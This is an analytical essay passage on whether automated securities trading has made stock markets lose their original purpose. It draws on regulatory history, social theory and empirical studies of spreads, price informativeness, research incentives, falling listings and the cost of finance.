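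Gong distinguishes the trades a program recommends from the trades a firm makes, because limits and approvals can slow or stop a recommended trade. The protection from human approval depends on what the approver can see. A manager can catch an invented fact in a recommendation, but she can't tell from her own screen that managers at 50 other firms are looking at much the same recommendation. If she approves nearly every recommendation, her firm will be tempted to trade without waiting for her. Specialists on the NYSE floor also kept the final decision for about 30 years after computers could have made it, until rival exchanges no longer had to wait for the specialists' answer.

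## What it means for a market to keep its original purpose

In *High frequency trading*, a Fortune column published the day after the Flash Crash, Colin Barr (2010) accused regulators and exchanges of drifting from their "original duty". He described that duty as running a market in which small companies could raise capital and ordinary people could invest on fair terms.

People use a market's "purpose" to mean at least four things: what its founders wanted, what the law requires, what its users want, and whatever it does that keeps it in business. Many critics of automated trading complain that the market has lost its original purpose, which assumes that it once had only one.

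### Four meanings of purpose

The NYSE began in 1792 with an agreement among 24 brokers who wanted to protect their income. They promised to charge customers at least a quarter of one percent and to give one another preference in their dealings. They traded mostly government bonds and bank shares that somebody already owned, and their agreement did not mention raising money for companies. If protecting brokers' income was the Exchange's original purpose, much of that purpose ended in 1975, when the SEC abolished fixed commissions, a change few customers wanted to reverse.

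Congress had broader aims. In the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* it declared that share trading was "affected with a national public interest". It wanted to protect interstate commerce, the national credit, the banking system and the government's power to tax, and to ensure "fair and honest markets". Tax was a concern because, according to a finding quoted in Steven Ramirez's encyclopedia entry on the Act, wild price swings made it hard to value securities and so to work out how much tax their owners owed.

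The 1975 amendments, now in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78k–1* of the U.S. Code, set more specific aims. Congress wanted efficient execution of trades, fair competition among brokers and markets, and wide access to quotes and trade reports. It also wanted brokers to be able to reach the best market and investors to be able to trade with each other without a dealer. Efficiency and reaching the best market took priority over avoiding the dealer. This matters today because wholesalers, who are dealers, fill many small investors' orders themselves.

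None of the five aims mentions raising capital or setting accurate prices. The SEC describes them as guidance towards Congress's ultimate goals of serving the public interest, protecting investors and keeping markets fair and orderly. In 1996 Congress added capital formation, the raising of money by companies, to what the SEC must consider when making rules. In 2012 it gave the SEC 90 days to report on whether pricing shares in cents had reduced the number of companies going public. The legal purpose has therefore changed several times, so anyone who says a market has abandoned it needs to specify the date of the version they mean.

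Users of a market want different things. A pension fund with a large order wants to hide it, and other traders want to see it. A young company wants buyers for new shares, while a high-frequency firm wants to reach an old quote before its rivals do. Somebody has to decide which users count before "what users want" can be a single purpose.

The last meaning, called here the market's sustaining function, covers any activity that an exchange could not stop without losing the fees, traders or legal permission it needs to operate. Fast matching qualifies, because the NYSE lost business when its first matching engine was slow. Accurate pricing is harder to classify. Investors would probably leave a market whose prices meant nothing, but a gradual loss of accuracy might not reduce the exchange's fees.

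### How purposes change

The philosopher James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers change institutions in two stages. In the introduction stage, people use computers as tools for a standard job and ask how well the computers do it. In the permeation stage, computers have become part of the activity, and people start asking what the activity is and what it is worth. Moor expected computers to change "the basic nature or purpose" of many institutions.

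One of Moor's examples was voting. Officials had used computers to count votes for years. In the 1984 presidential election, television networks also used them to project the result, and announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. If some of those people stayed at home because they had heard the news, computers had affected the vote as well as counting it. According to Moor, people then had to ask what a fair election was, as well as how efficiently computers counted votes.

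The SEC has faced similar questions. In 1998 it had to decide what separated an exchange from a private trading network, and in 2016 whether a quote behind 38 miles of coiled fibre was available "immediately". But new questions are weak evidence of a new purpose. In 1934, before exchanges had computers, Congress was already asking what counted as a fair market. Moor also called his two stages a conjecture, and he did not measure how many votes the networks' projections changed.

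The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a reason why people might not notice a change of this kind. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), he separated manifest functions, the useful results people intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi. The ceremonies did not bring rain, but they strengthened the group's unity by gathering its scattered members for a shared activity.

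Matching orders was a manifest function of the NYSE specialist, and an engineer asked to automate it had no reason to specify the interpreting and policing that the specialist also did at his post. Those functions were latent, in Merton's sense, to the people buying the computers, but not to the brokers who relied on them and knew their value.

Merton also thought that technique could turn means into ends. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the audio magazine Mars Hill Audio, that "know-how" acquires an ultimate value. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the technical means they have. Speed, efficiency and precise measurement then become goals in areas of life where people would once have thought them inappropriate.

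Winner warns that what people cut out when they rebuild a practice "may never reach anyone's awareness". He describes a hotel clerk who can book a room in moments by computer. Guests no longer expect a handwritten note from the innkeeper that arrives three weeks late and recalls some detail of last year's visit. The note can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it, and a hotel that counts bookings will see only an improvement.

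The 1975 amendments can be read as reverse adaptation, because Congress began with the opportunity that new computing and communications had created, then listed aims that computers serve well. But customers had complained about dealers and commissions long before automation was possible. Keith Funston was already calling dependable trading the market's "sole purpose" in 1962, so people could value trading for its own sake without computers.

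Winner also relies heavily on examples of loss. He admits that we can imagine technologies that preserve or even improve the qualities he cares about, but he thinks we mostly use ones that don't. His examples can't show how often we do so.

Political scientists have studied gradual change in institutions without giving machines a special role. Streeck and Thelen (2005) sort such change into several types in *Beyond Continuity*, and they object that researchers tend to record it as minor adjustments that keep an old system running. Four of their terms fit episodes in this history.

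| Term | What happens | Example from securities markets |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new parts to an institution, and the additions gradually change the whole | The NYSE put automatic delivery, screens and then a matching engine around the specialist |
| Drift | A rule stays the same while conditions change, so its effects change | Market makers met their duty to quote by bidding a cent |
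| Conversion | People put an existing arrangement to a new use | Dark pools set prices from quotes that the SEC had made public so investors could compare markets |
| Displacement | A minor arrangement takes over from the dominant one | Electronic exchanges took most of the NYSE's trading |

The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who wrote the book's chapter on drift, applied the idea to American social programmes. As jobs and families changed, the programmes protected people less well, even where politicians had not openly cut them.

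Layering fits piecemeal automation best. For about 30 years, each project added something to the NYSE for a local reason and left the specialist in place, but the additions changed how many orders reached him and how long he had to respond. One sign of layering is a part that keeps its title but does less and less of the work. Moor's account depends on people asking new questions, and Winner's on people wanting new things, but most of the NYSE's managers still wanted a floor run by specialists. Drift helps explain how a purpose could later disappear without anyone repealing it.

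Béland and Powell relay the criticism that all these terms often describe an episode of change without explaining it. The criticism is fair here, because someone who knew the word "layering" in 1976 could not have used it to predict that brokers would one day stop coming to the specialist's post. Explaining that requires the details in section 3, especially the rule that let other markets ignore a quote if it depended on a person. Each addition changed what the next person could do profitably, and "layering" leaves out those incentives.

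### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, wanted people to stop relying on stated aims. He wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and he saw no point in saying a system had a purpose that it constantly failed to achieve.

One of Beer's examples was a car company that was slow to get spare parts to his garage. He guessed that the company was trying to limit the money it tied up in stock. To him, as a customer with a broken car, it ran a system for not supplying parts. Beer accepted that the observer attributes a purpose to a system, so he was not claiming that this was the company's one true aim.

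The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. He argued that, taken literally, it means a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients and New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure all its patients, which is hard, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect of running the buses. If every failure and side effect counts as an aim, there is no way to describe something as a failure or a side effect.

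The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 supports Alexander's view over Beer's. The exchanges cancelled the trades in which shares had sold for a cent that same evening, and regulators later introduced price bands to prevent such trades. These responses suggest that the one-cent sales were unintended, yet Beer's maxim would make them part of the stock market's purpose that day.

Readers who defended the maxim mostly meant a weaker claim, which Alexander restates in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title uses the maxim's initials). The claim is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agrees, but adds that the job may be difficult, or that several groups may be working toward different goals. He also points out that stated aims help predict what a system will do. Iran's intelligence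 agency often fails to keep Israeli agents out, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to will predict its behaviour better than someone who doesn't.

The race for speed is a harder case than the crash because it has outlasted years of criticism and exchanges earn money from it, which makes it look like a hidden purpose. But an exchange can't easily switch to auctions on its own, so its managers might dislike the race and still take part. The race's survival shows only that nobody with enough power to end it has found that worth doing, not that anybody designed the market for it.

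One of Alexander's readers quotes the well-known systems writer Donella Meadows, who advised deducing a system's purpose from its behaviour rather than its stated goals. Alexander accepts this usage for systems that nobody designed and that contain no people. A securities market is an in-between case, because people designed all its parts and argued about what each part was for, but nobody designed the whole.

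Beer's advice is therefore useful for studying the whole market, as long as one separates the effects that sustain the market from its other effects. Fares, unlike exhaust fumes, help to keep a bus running. Similarly, an exchange that lost its fees from fast traders might have to change its business, but it would welcome an end to absurd prices. Even so, calling the fees the market's purpose would mislead anyone who takes "purpose" to mean what people were trying to achieve.

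### Four verdicts on share buybacks

Companies can return money to investors by buying back their own shares. In many years since the 1980s, American companies have spent more on buybacks than they have raised by selling new shares. Whether this proves that the stock market has stopped doing its job, as critics sometimes claim, depends on what one considers its purpose to be.

| Meaning of purpose | Has the market kept it? |
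|---|---|
| What the founders of 1792 wanted | Yes, as far as buybacks go. A broker can earn a commission on a buyback as on any other order |
| What the law requires | Mostly. Buybacks are compatible with fair and efficient trading, but the 1996 concern with capital formation gives some reason for doubt |
| What users want | Yes for shareholders who want cash. The total does not show whether young companies can raise it |
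| What keeps the market in business | Yes. Exchanges earn fees when people trade existing shares, whoever buys them |

Whether a company can legally buy back its own shares also depends on how it buys them. Buying heavily at the close could push up the share price, the kind of manipulation Congress worried about in 1934. Since 1982 an SEC rule has protected companies from a charge of manipulation if they keep their purchases within limits on timing, price and volume.

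A net total is poor evidence that the market has failed in Barr's "original duty", even though that is the standard by which it seems to fail most clearly. If one old company buys back $60 billion of shares while 50 young companies raise $20 billion between them, $40 billion leaves the market on balance. Yet all 50 young companies have their money, and some of it may have come from the old company's shareholders, who had $60 billion to reinvest. The total could also be positive in a year when a few giants raised a great deal and small companies raised nothing. Barr's complaint was about small companies in particular. The fall in new listings he cited, from an average of 530 a year in 1990–2000 to 122 in 2001–2009, is more relevant, although the earlier period includes the internet boom.

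### Was there a better past?

A market can lose only a purpose it once served. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished enterprise, which he defined as forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life, from speculation, or forecasting the psychology of the market. He thought speculation did little harm as long as enterprise was the larger activity. But he wrote that speculation had enormous influence in New York, and he warned of the danger when enterprise "becomes the bubble on a whirlpool of speculation". He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the prettiest faces, who try to guess which faces the other entrants will choose.

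Before computers arrived, Congress had already found that manipulation and excessive speculation were making share prices a poor guide to value. Exchanges had also traded mainly existing securities since 1792. The claim that the stock market financed industry until it was computerized is therefore wrong, at least for New York.

This objection is limited, because Keynes and Congress were describing abuses after a great crash, and neither measured how well prices served their purpose in ordinary years. Even if a market had always served its purpose badly, it could still get worse.

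Critics of automation can also draw on Keynes's own argument. He thought London suffered less from speculation than New York partly because trading in London was expensive, with high commissions, a wide dealer's spread and a heavy tax on transfers. He suggested that the American government might tax share transactions to discourage speculation. If he was right, the narrow spreads and low commissions that defenders of automation cite as its main achievement would encourage speculation. He had no way of testing this, and cheap trading also helps people act on careful research.

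It is also hard to tell from complaints when a market lost its purpose. Danzig (2022) observes in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that people commonly defend markets as neutral tools for allocating resources, and begin to dispute the values built into markets when they fail. Congress wrote the 1934 Act after the 1929 crash, and Barr's column appeared the day after the Flash Crash. A purpose could have faded during calm years without much protest, or been just as weak decades before anyone complained.

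### What would show that a purpose had been lost

To show that automation made a market lose its original purpose, someone would have to say what that purpose was and whose it was. They would need evidence that the market serves it less well than it used to, not just that it falls short of an ideal. They would also need a comparison that separates the effects of automation from those of other changes at the time.

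One purpose of a stock market is to set prices that reflect what companies will earn. Economists measure price informativeness, which is how well share prices predict companies' later earnings. The table gives invented figures for an exchange that automated trading in half its shares and waited ten years to automate the rest. The figures show how much of the variation in later earnings across companies was predicted by their share prices.

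| Shares | Before automation of the first half | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated first | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Still traded by people | 30% | 28% | −2 points |

Something other than automation presumably caused the two-point fall in the shares still traded by people. If it affected both halves equally, automation accounts for the other eight points of the fall in the automated half. But if both halves had fallen by ten points, there would be no reason to blame automation. In a real market the comparison would be less reliable, because prices in the two halves would affect each other through arbitrage, and exchanges rarely choose at random which shares to automate first.

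An eight-point fall would show that the market was doing the job worse. Whether it had lost its purpose would depend on what people did next. If investors left, the exchange's income fell and its managers or the SEC tried to repair the damage, the market would still have its purpose but be serving it badly, like the hospital that can't cure every patient. If trading and fees kept growing and the people in charge knew about the fall but did nothing, that would be good evidence that the purpose was lost, because accurate pricing would no longer help keep the market going or be a goal of anyone with power over it.

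The same approach works for raising capital. The relevant finding would be that companies of similar size and prospects paid more than before automation to sell new shares, or could no longer sell them, because of how the shares traded. If those companies instead preferred to raise money privately, the stock market might have lost some of its role without anyone being worse off.

The test can't show what happened to the work that specialists and brokers did by talking to each other. Before the NYSE automated most of its trading, nobody measured how much those conversations contributed to prices or to traders' conduct, so there is no baseline.

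## Evidence on whether automated markets still do their job

In 2003 the NYSE automated some shares before others, much as in section 7's imaginary experiment, but for only one task and over four months. Evidence about the market's other jobs is less direct, because laws, investors and companies were changing at the same time as the machines.

### The cost of a small trade

Until 2003, clerks at the specialists' posts on the NYSE typed in each share's best bid and offer by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software called autoquote, which published a new quote whenever the order book changed. The exchange started with six large, active shares on January 29, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on May 27. Specialists still executed most trades. The change mattered mainly to trading programs, which could now detect immediately that a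 spread had widened and post a better price.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, compared shares that had autoquote with shares still waiting for it on the same days. Anything that affected every share, such as the general rise in prices that spring, therefore couldn't explain a difference between the two groups. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value traded. Message traffic in the most active shares rose by about half as autoquote arrived, far more than people could plausibly account for.

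Spreads narrowed in the largest fifth of companies. The distance between the quoted price and the midpoint of the bid and offer fell by half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), compared with an average of 5.3 basis points between 2001 and 2005. The price investors paid, which is often better than the quote, improved by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect in the smallest two-fifths of companies, but the NYSE had switched most of those shares at the end, which left few others to compare them with.

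Market makers as a group earned more, although the researchers had expected trading programs to compete with them and cut their income. Suppose an investor buys at $50.02 when the midpoint is $50.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $50.015. The investor paid 2 cents to trade at once, but the seller lost 1.5 cents of that because the midpoint rose after the sale. This table uses invented figures to show how investors and market makers could both gain.

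| | Investor pays | Seller loses when the price moves | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before autoquote | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| After autoquote | 1.8 cents | 1.0 cent | 0.8 cents |

Firms' programs could cancel an old quote before a better-informed trader reached it, so the firms lost less. They passed on only part of the saving, and Hendershott and colleagues suspected this was because few firms had good programs in 2003 and those firms faced little competition. In the version published in 2011, they kept their main conclusion that algorithmic trading narrows spreads, especially for large companies.

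This is good evidence of cause and effect, but the effect is small compared with the long fall in spreads. Charles Jones, one of the three economists, found in other work that spreads on the 30 shares in the Dow averaged roughly 0.6 percent of the price between 1928 and 2000. Spreads on the largest fifth of NYSE companies were about 0.07 percent between 2001 and 2005. Part of the difference came from the switch to pricing in cents in 2001, which ended a minimum spread of a sixteenth of a dollar. On a $50 share, that minimum was 0.125 percent of the price.

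A small order in a large company's shares now costs almost as little to trade as the rules allow. In September 2024 the SEC voted to allow half-cent quotes for shares with the narrowest spreads, because the one-cent minimum was stopping competition from narrowing those spreads further.

### Large orders and bad days

Autoquote also reduced the number of shares on offer at the best price. Hendershott and colleagues estimate that an increase in algorithmic trading large enough to narrow the spread by 10 percent also cut the amount available by about 4 percent, from an average of $92,000. Someone who wanted all $92,000 would save 10 percent of the spread on most of the order, and would pay more overall only in the unlikely case that the last 4 percent cost more than three times the usual spread.

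A pension fund buying 30,000 shares at the sample's average price of $45.90 would spend about $1.4 million, 15 times the value of the shares on offer. Its trading cost depends mostly on how far the price moves during the hours it takes a program to buy the shares in small pieces, and the spread indicates little about that movement.

Robert Korajczyk and Dermot Murphy studied what happened in Canada after the regulator began charging trading firms for each message in 2012. High-frequency firms cut back. Spreads widened, as Hendershott and colleagues' results would suggest, but large institutional orders moved prices less than before. Korajczyk and Murphy concluded that high-frequency trading is associated with lower costs for small, uninformed trades and higher costs for large, informed ones. Vincent van Kervel and Albert Menkveld found in Swedish data that fast firms at first took the other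 side of large orders, then switched to trading in the same direction as the best-informed orders.

Both studies compare electronic markets with slightly different electronic markets. Donald MacKenzie believed that large investors pay less than they did when floor brokers handled their orders, and the fall in commissions makes this likely. But large investors have gained less from fast trading than small investors have, and some would do better with less fast trading.

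Low costs on an ordinary day are also a poor guide to a day like May 6, 2010. In a 2018 study of sudden, extreme price movements in American shares, the economist Jonathan Brogaard and five colleagues found that when a single share moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average bought what others were selling or sold what others were buying. When several shares moved sharply together, they took more liquidity than they supplied. An investor can therefore rely on them when one company is in trouble but not when the whole market is, which fits what happened in the crashes described earlier. The specialists of 1962 and 1987 could also provide only limited support, so it is hard to say whether support in a general fall has become weaker or has just failed in a new way.

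### How well prices predict earnings

Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, measured price informativeness for the non-financial companies in the S&P 500 from 1960 to 2014. For each year they estimated

later earnings/assets = *a* + *b* × log(market value/assets) + *c* × (current earnings/assets) + industry effect + error

for earnings one, three and five years later. Price informativeness is *b* multiplied by the standard deviation of log(market value/assets), a measure of how widely companies' valuations differ that year.

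In the 1960s, if two companies in the same industry each had $100 million of assets and equal earnings, but one had a valuation one standard deviation higher, then five years later that company typically earned $4.1 million a year more. In the 2000s the difference was $6.3 million. The table gives this difference for each decade and horizon, in dollars per $100 of assets.

| Decade | After one year | After three years | After five years |
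|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.00 | 3.11 | 4.12 |
| 1970s | 2.02 | 3.82 | 4.02 |
| 1980s | 2.41 | 4.19 | 6.00 |
| 1990s | 2.41 | 4.52 | 5.61 |
| 2000s | 2.50 | 4.67 | 6.27 |
| 2010–14 | 2.32 | 3.95 | Not available |

Bai and colleagues fitted a straight line to the yearly figures and estimated the rise from 1960 to 2010 at about 60 percent for the three-year horizon and 80 percent for the five-year horizon. Longer horizons matter more for investment because a company may take over a year to carry out a plan and longer to profit from it.

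It is difficult to credit automated trading with the rise, because at the five-year horizon nearly all of it came between the 1970s and the 1980s, when specialists still executed most NYSE trades. Bai and colleagues also found no break in 2000–2002, when cent pricing and new disclosure and accounting rules arrived. The same timing counts against the claim that matching engines ruined prices, at least for large companies. Computers may still have helped by making it easier for professional investors to analyse companies. Institutions' average stake in a company rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 60 percent in 2014, and prices predicted earnings better where institutions owned more.

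Prices could also have improved because companies disclosed more, in which case managers would learn nothing new from prices. Bai and colleagues looked for signs that managers also knew more. They found that companies' investment, including research and development, had become a better predictor of their later earnings, which suggests that investors were producing information managers could use. But managers might have learned more on their own and also disclosed more, and Bai and colleagues accept that none of their tests for separating these explanations is perfect.

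Bai, Philippon and Savov had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in a draft circulated by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Using share and bond prices, they reported that the information in those prices had not increased since 1960. Such different conclusions from the same economists suggest that the result depends a good deal on how one measures the information in prices.

### Large companies and the rest

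Outside the S&P 500, prices appear to have become less informative. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a change in which companies were listed, because the growth of Nasdaq in the 1980s brought in many whose earnings were hard to predict. In *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017) argue that most of the S&P 500's improvement also came from a change in its members, which had become older and larger. On their account, prices had not become better at predicting the earnings of a given kind of company, and had become worse at predicting those of the average public company.

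In *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) sorted companies into four groups by size and growth. Using Bai and colleagues' measure, they found that share prices had become more informative about large, fast-growing companies and less informative about the other three groups. A company's size explained the difference better than whether it belonged to the S&P 500.

They then tried to remove the effects of growth and volatility to estimate how much of the uncertainty investors had resolved about a company's own earnings.

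| Companies | 1960s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fast-growing | 36% | 44% | 95% |
| Large, slow-growing | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Small, fast-growing | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Small, slow-growing | 6% | 10% | 17% |

These figures are rough. The estimate for small, fast-growing companies dropped from 84 percent to 8 percent within a decade, which seems implausible. The 95 percent figure is a ceiling the economists imposed because one result came out above 100 percent. The increase for large, fast-growing companies is probably too large to be noise alone.

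Farboodi and colleagues attribute this to how much an investor can earn from research. Suppose $100,000 of research shows that a share is 2 percent too cheap, and an investor can buy 1 percent of the company before the price moves. She makes $2 million if the company is worth $10 billion, but only $40,000 if it is worth $200 million, which is less than the research cost. As the largest companies grew, so did the profit from studying them. Cheaper computing helped investors study every kind of company, and their private information about all four groups increased sharply in the 2000s. But most of the increase was in information about the companies where research was most profitable.

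This links the gap more to automated analysis than to automated trading. The two are easy to confuse because they spread in the same years, but investors could have used computers to study only the biggest companies even if markets had kept matching orders by hand.

### Faster reactions and less research

Prices now absorb public news very quickly. In *Warp Speed Price Moves*, Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) studied after-hours trading, when most American companies publish their earnings, and found that the announcing company's share price almost always jumps. Other companies' prices and the market as a whole also become more likely to jump. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that high-frequency traders' orders predict price changes over the next few seconds, so these traders help prices correct only slightly sooner than they otherwise would.

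A jump also suggests that the earlier price did not reflect the news. Suppose an investor spends $300,000 to find out that a company's sales are better than expected. The shares trade at $50 and will be worth $52 after the company reports next month. She buys 400,000 shares at an average of $51 and makes $400,000, or $100,000 after research costs. Her buying moves the price toward $52 before the report appears.

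Now suppose programs notice her steady buying and buy ahead of her, so that she pays $51.40 on average. Her trading gain falls to $240,000, which is $60,000 less than the research cost her. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, the programs have taken part of the payment that made research worthwhile, and she doesn't do the research again. Next time, the price stays at $50 until the report comes out, when programs raise it to $52 in a fraction of a second. Anyone who measures only the reaction to the report will conclude that the market has become more efficient.

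Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of a share's price movement came before an earnings report and how much came with it. Suppose the news in a report will raise a share from $50 to $52. If an investor who has researched the company lifts the price to $51.50 by buying beforehand, only 50 cents of the rise is left when the report comes out. If nobody does the research, the full $2 is left. Using SEC data on 54,879 company-quarters, Weller found that for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, prices contained 9 to 13 percent less of the coming information, up to a month before the report.

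Programs don't choose shares at random, so they might trade more in companies that people research less. An SEC experiment designed for a different purpose helps with this problem. For two years from October 2016, the SEC raised the tick from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies. According to an SEC staff paper, *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices*, one group only had to be quoted in five-cent steps, another also had to trade in them, and a third also faced a rule restricting trading centres from matching prices. Comparable shares kept one-cent steps.

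A five-cent tick makes it more expensive to step ahead of someone else's order. *Tick Size Tolls* reports that algorithmic trading fell in the affected shares and that price movements before earnings announcements anticipated the results better. Visits to the SEC's online archive of company filings increased before the announcements, a fairly direct sign that people were doing research. Prices and trading volume reacted less when the earnings were announced.

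The wider tick also made trading more expensive in shares whose spreads would otherwise have been under five cents, and there is evidence that prices responded more slowly to company news. The experiment therefore supports both parts of the argument. Discouraging trading programs led people to look for more information but slowed the use of information already available.

It is less clear how much the lost research matters. Yesha Yadav, a law professor, argues in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015) that it matters a great deal, because regulation relies heavily on share prices as a guide to how well companies use investors' money. If prices become a worse guide, rules built on that assumption work less well. But Weller measured information that companies were about to publish anyway, and learning it three weeks early makes little difference to a decision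 about a factory that will run for 20 years. The loss would be more serious if the same investors had also been finding out things that no earnings report contains, but Weller's measure can't show whether they were.

Investors can also do too much research. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that as information gets cheaper, traders spend too much on it and trade too heavily on what they learn. An investor's profit from knowing something first can exceed what everyone else gains from the better price. A fall in research could therefore be a saving, though nobody has measured whether it was one in this case.

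### Fewer listed companies

The economists Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz found that the number of companies listed on American exchanges roughly halved, from 8,025 in 1996 to about 4,100 in 2012. That was fewer than in 1975. Fewer companies also went public. Jay Ritter, Xiaohui Gao and Zhongyan Zhu counted an average of 310 a year between 1980 and 2000, and 99 a year between 2001 and 2012. Among companies with annual sales below $50 million, the average fell from 165 to 28.

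In reports for the accounting firm Grant Thornton in 2008 and 2009, David Weild, a former vice chairman of Nasdaq, and Edward Kim argued that small companies had stopped listing because nobody would support their shares. In their view, wide spreads had once paid for that support. Suppose 20,000 of a small company's shares trade each day and its dealer keeps 10 cents a share. The dealer earns $2,000 a day, or about $500,000 a year, enough to employ an analyst to write about the company and a salesman to find it investors. If the dealer keeps 2 cents a share, it earns about $100,000 a year and can no longer afford the analyst. They blamed the loss of this income on the 1996 Order Handling Rules, the electronic networks and the switch to pricing shares in cents.

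The start of the decline fits their account. By Ritter's count, 677 companies went public in 1996 and about 280 in 1998, just after the Order Handling Rules took effect. This drop came too early to have been caused by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the costs of being a public company and which many executives blamed for the decline. But new listings recovered to nearly 480 in 1999, when the new trading rules were in place and technology shares were booming.

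The switch to cents in 2001 is a less likely cause. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* cites evidence that the switch had little effect on small companies' shares, because their spreads were already far wider than the minimum. If dealers' buying and selling prices for a share are 30 cents apart, a rule allowing a one-cent gap hardly matters. Dealers could also make up for narrower spreads by trading more.

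Supporters of Weild and Kim's argument had pressed for the SEC's five-cent experiment, hoping that market makers would earn more and take more interest in small companies. A temporary trial couldn't show whether more companies would list, but researchers could measure how investors revalued the affected shares. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) found that the wider tick lowered the prices of affected shares with narrow spreads by 1.75 to 3.2 percent. A company whose share price falls raises less money for each share it sells, so the experiment made capital more expensive for some of the small companies it was meant to help.

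Gao, Ritter and Zhu offered another explanation. They thought a small company increasingly gained more by selling itself to a large one, which could bring its product to market quickly, than by staying independent. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies, were selling more of them to other companies and taking fewer public. Small companies that did go public had become less profitable, and had given investors poor returns for three decades.

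The sales alone don't settle the matter, since Weild and Kim could reply that owners sell to a bigger company because the stock market no longer works well for small ones. The poor returns are harder for them to explain. If a lack of analysts and dealers had left shares in good small companies underpriced, the investors who bought them should have done well. Returns were also poor in the 1980s, when spreads were wide and dealers had plenty of income.

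The 1996 law that required the SEC to consider capital formation also made it easier for private companies to raise money across state lines and for private funds to take in more investors. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa found that this increased the supply of money to older start-ups, which could then grow to a size that few private companies used to reach. They interpret the fall in listings as founders choosing to stay private rather than as a failure of the stock market. The law passed in the same year as the Order Handling Rules, so the timing of the decline doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

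Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that the number of listed companies outside the United States rose from about 30,700 in 1996 to 39,400 in 2012. Exchanges in Toronto, Paris and London had electronic order books for much of this period, so automatic matching doesn't by itself drive companies away. Doidge and his coauthors attributed nearly half of America's shortfall in listed companies to companies leaving the exchanges, mostly because other companies bought them. This supports the emphasis on acquisitions. The comparison with foreign markets is a poor test of Weild and Kim's more specific claim, because foreign exchanges often had different tick sizes.

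The number of listed companies has also fallen in London, where the American rules do not apply. AIM, London's market for smaller companies, had almost 1,700 companies in 2007 and roughly 700 at the end of 2024, although market makers still quote many of its shares.

Automation may also have affected small companies indirectly. *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) suggests that large companies gain most from faster computers because they have longer histories and more activity to analyse. Investors who know more about a company face less risk and will accept a lower return, so the company can raise money more cheaply and grow. MIT Sloan likewise reports that the lack of research on small companies makes it harder for them to raise finance. The idea connects the pricing gap to the listing gap, but it remains a hypothesis, and it would better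 explain why small companies grow slowly than why so many sell themselves.

The number of new listings has also varied too much for a permanent obstacle alone to explain it. Ritter counted 311 in 2021, about the average for 1980–2000, then 38 in 2022 and 72 in 2024. Trading was almost entirely electronic throughout, but interest rates and share prices changed a great deal, and company owners seem to have responded to them much as they did before automation.

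### The cost of finance as a whole

If computers made each task cheaper, the whole of finance should have become cheaper too. Thomas Philippon, one of the economists who measured price informativeness, tested this in 2015 with a simple ratio:

unit cost = annual income of the finance industry / assets the industry handles

Philippon found that for about 130 years Americans had paid financial firms between 1.5 and 2 percent a year on the assets the firms handled, including shares, loans and deposits. This figure covers everything that customers pay in fees, spreads and interest margins. The cost per dollar handled was nearly the same with data centres as it had been with paper ledgers.

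According to Bai and colleagues, the finance industry grew from 2.8 percent of American GDP in 1950 to a peak of 8.3 percent in 2006. At a unit cost of 2 percent, this would mean that the assets it handled grew from 1.4 times GDP to over four times GDP. In most industries, one would expect growth on that scale to lower the cost per dollar of assets.

One reply is that the work became harder, since banks now lend to young companies and poorer households they would once have turned away. Philippon allowed for this and still found a roughly constant cost. In 2013 the economist John Cochrane objected to treating the industry's size as evidence of waste. He wanted critics to show which activities were useless, and thought a lot of trading might be necessary to keep prices informative. A constant percentage cost can also hide a rising price for the same service. A fund that charges 1 percent earns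 twice as much when share prices double, though it does no more work.

Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein traced much of the industry's growth to investment management fees and household lending, neither of which has much to do with how an exchange matches orders. The speed race, at an estimated $5 billion a year worldwide, amounts to less than half of one percent of what American finance earned in 2006. The unit cost could therefore have stayed at 2 percent even if automation had made share trading free or doubled its cost.

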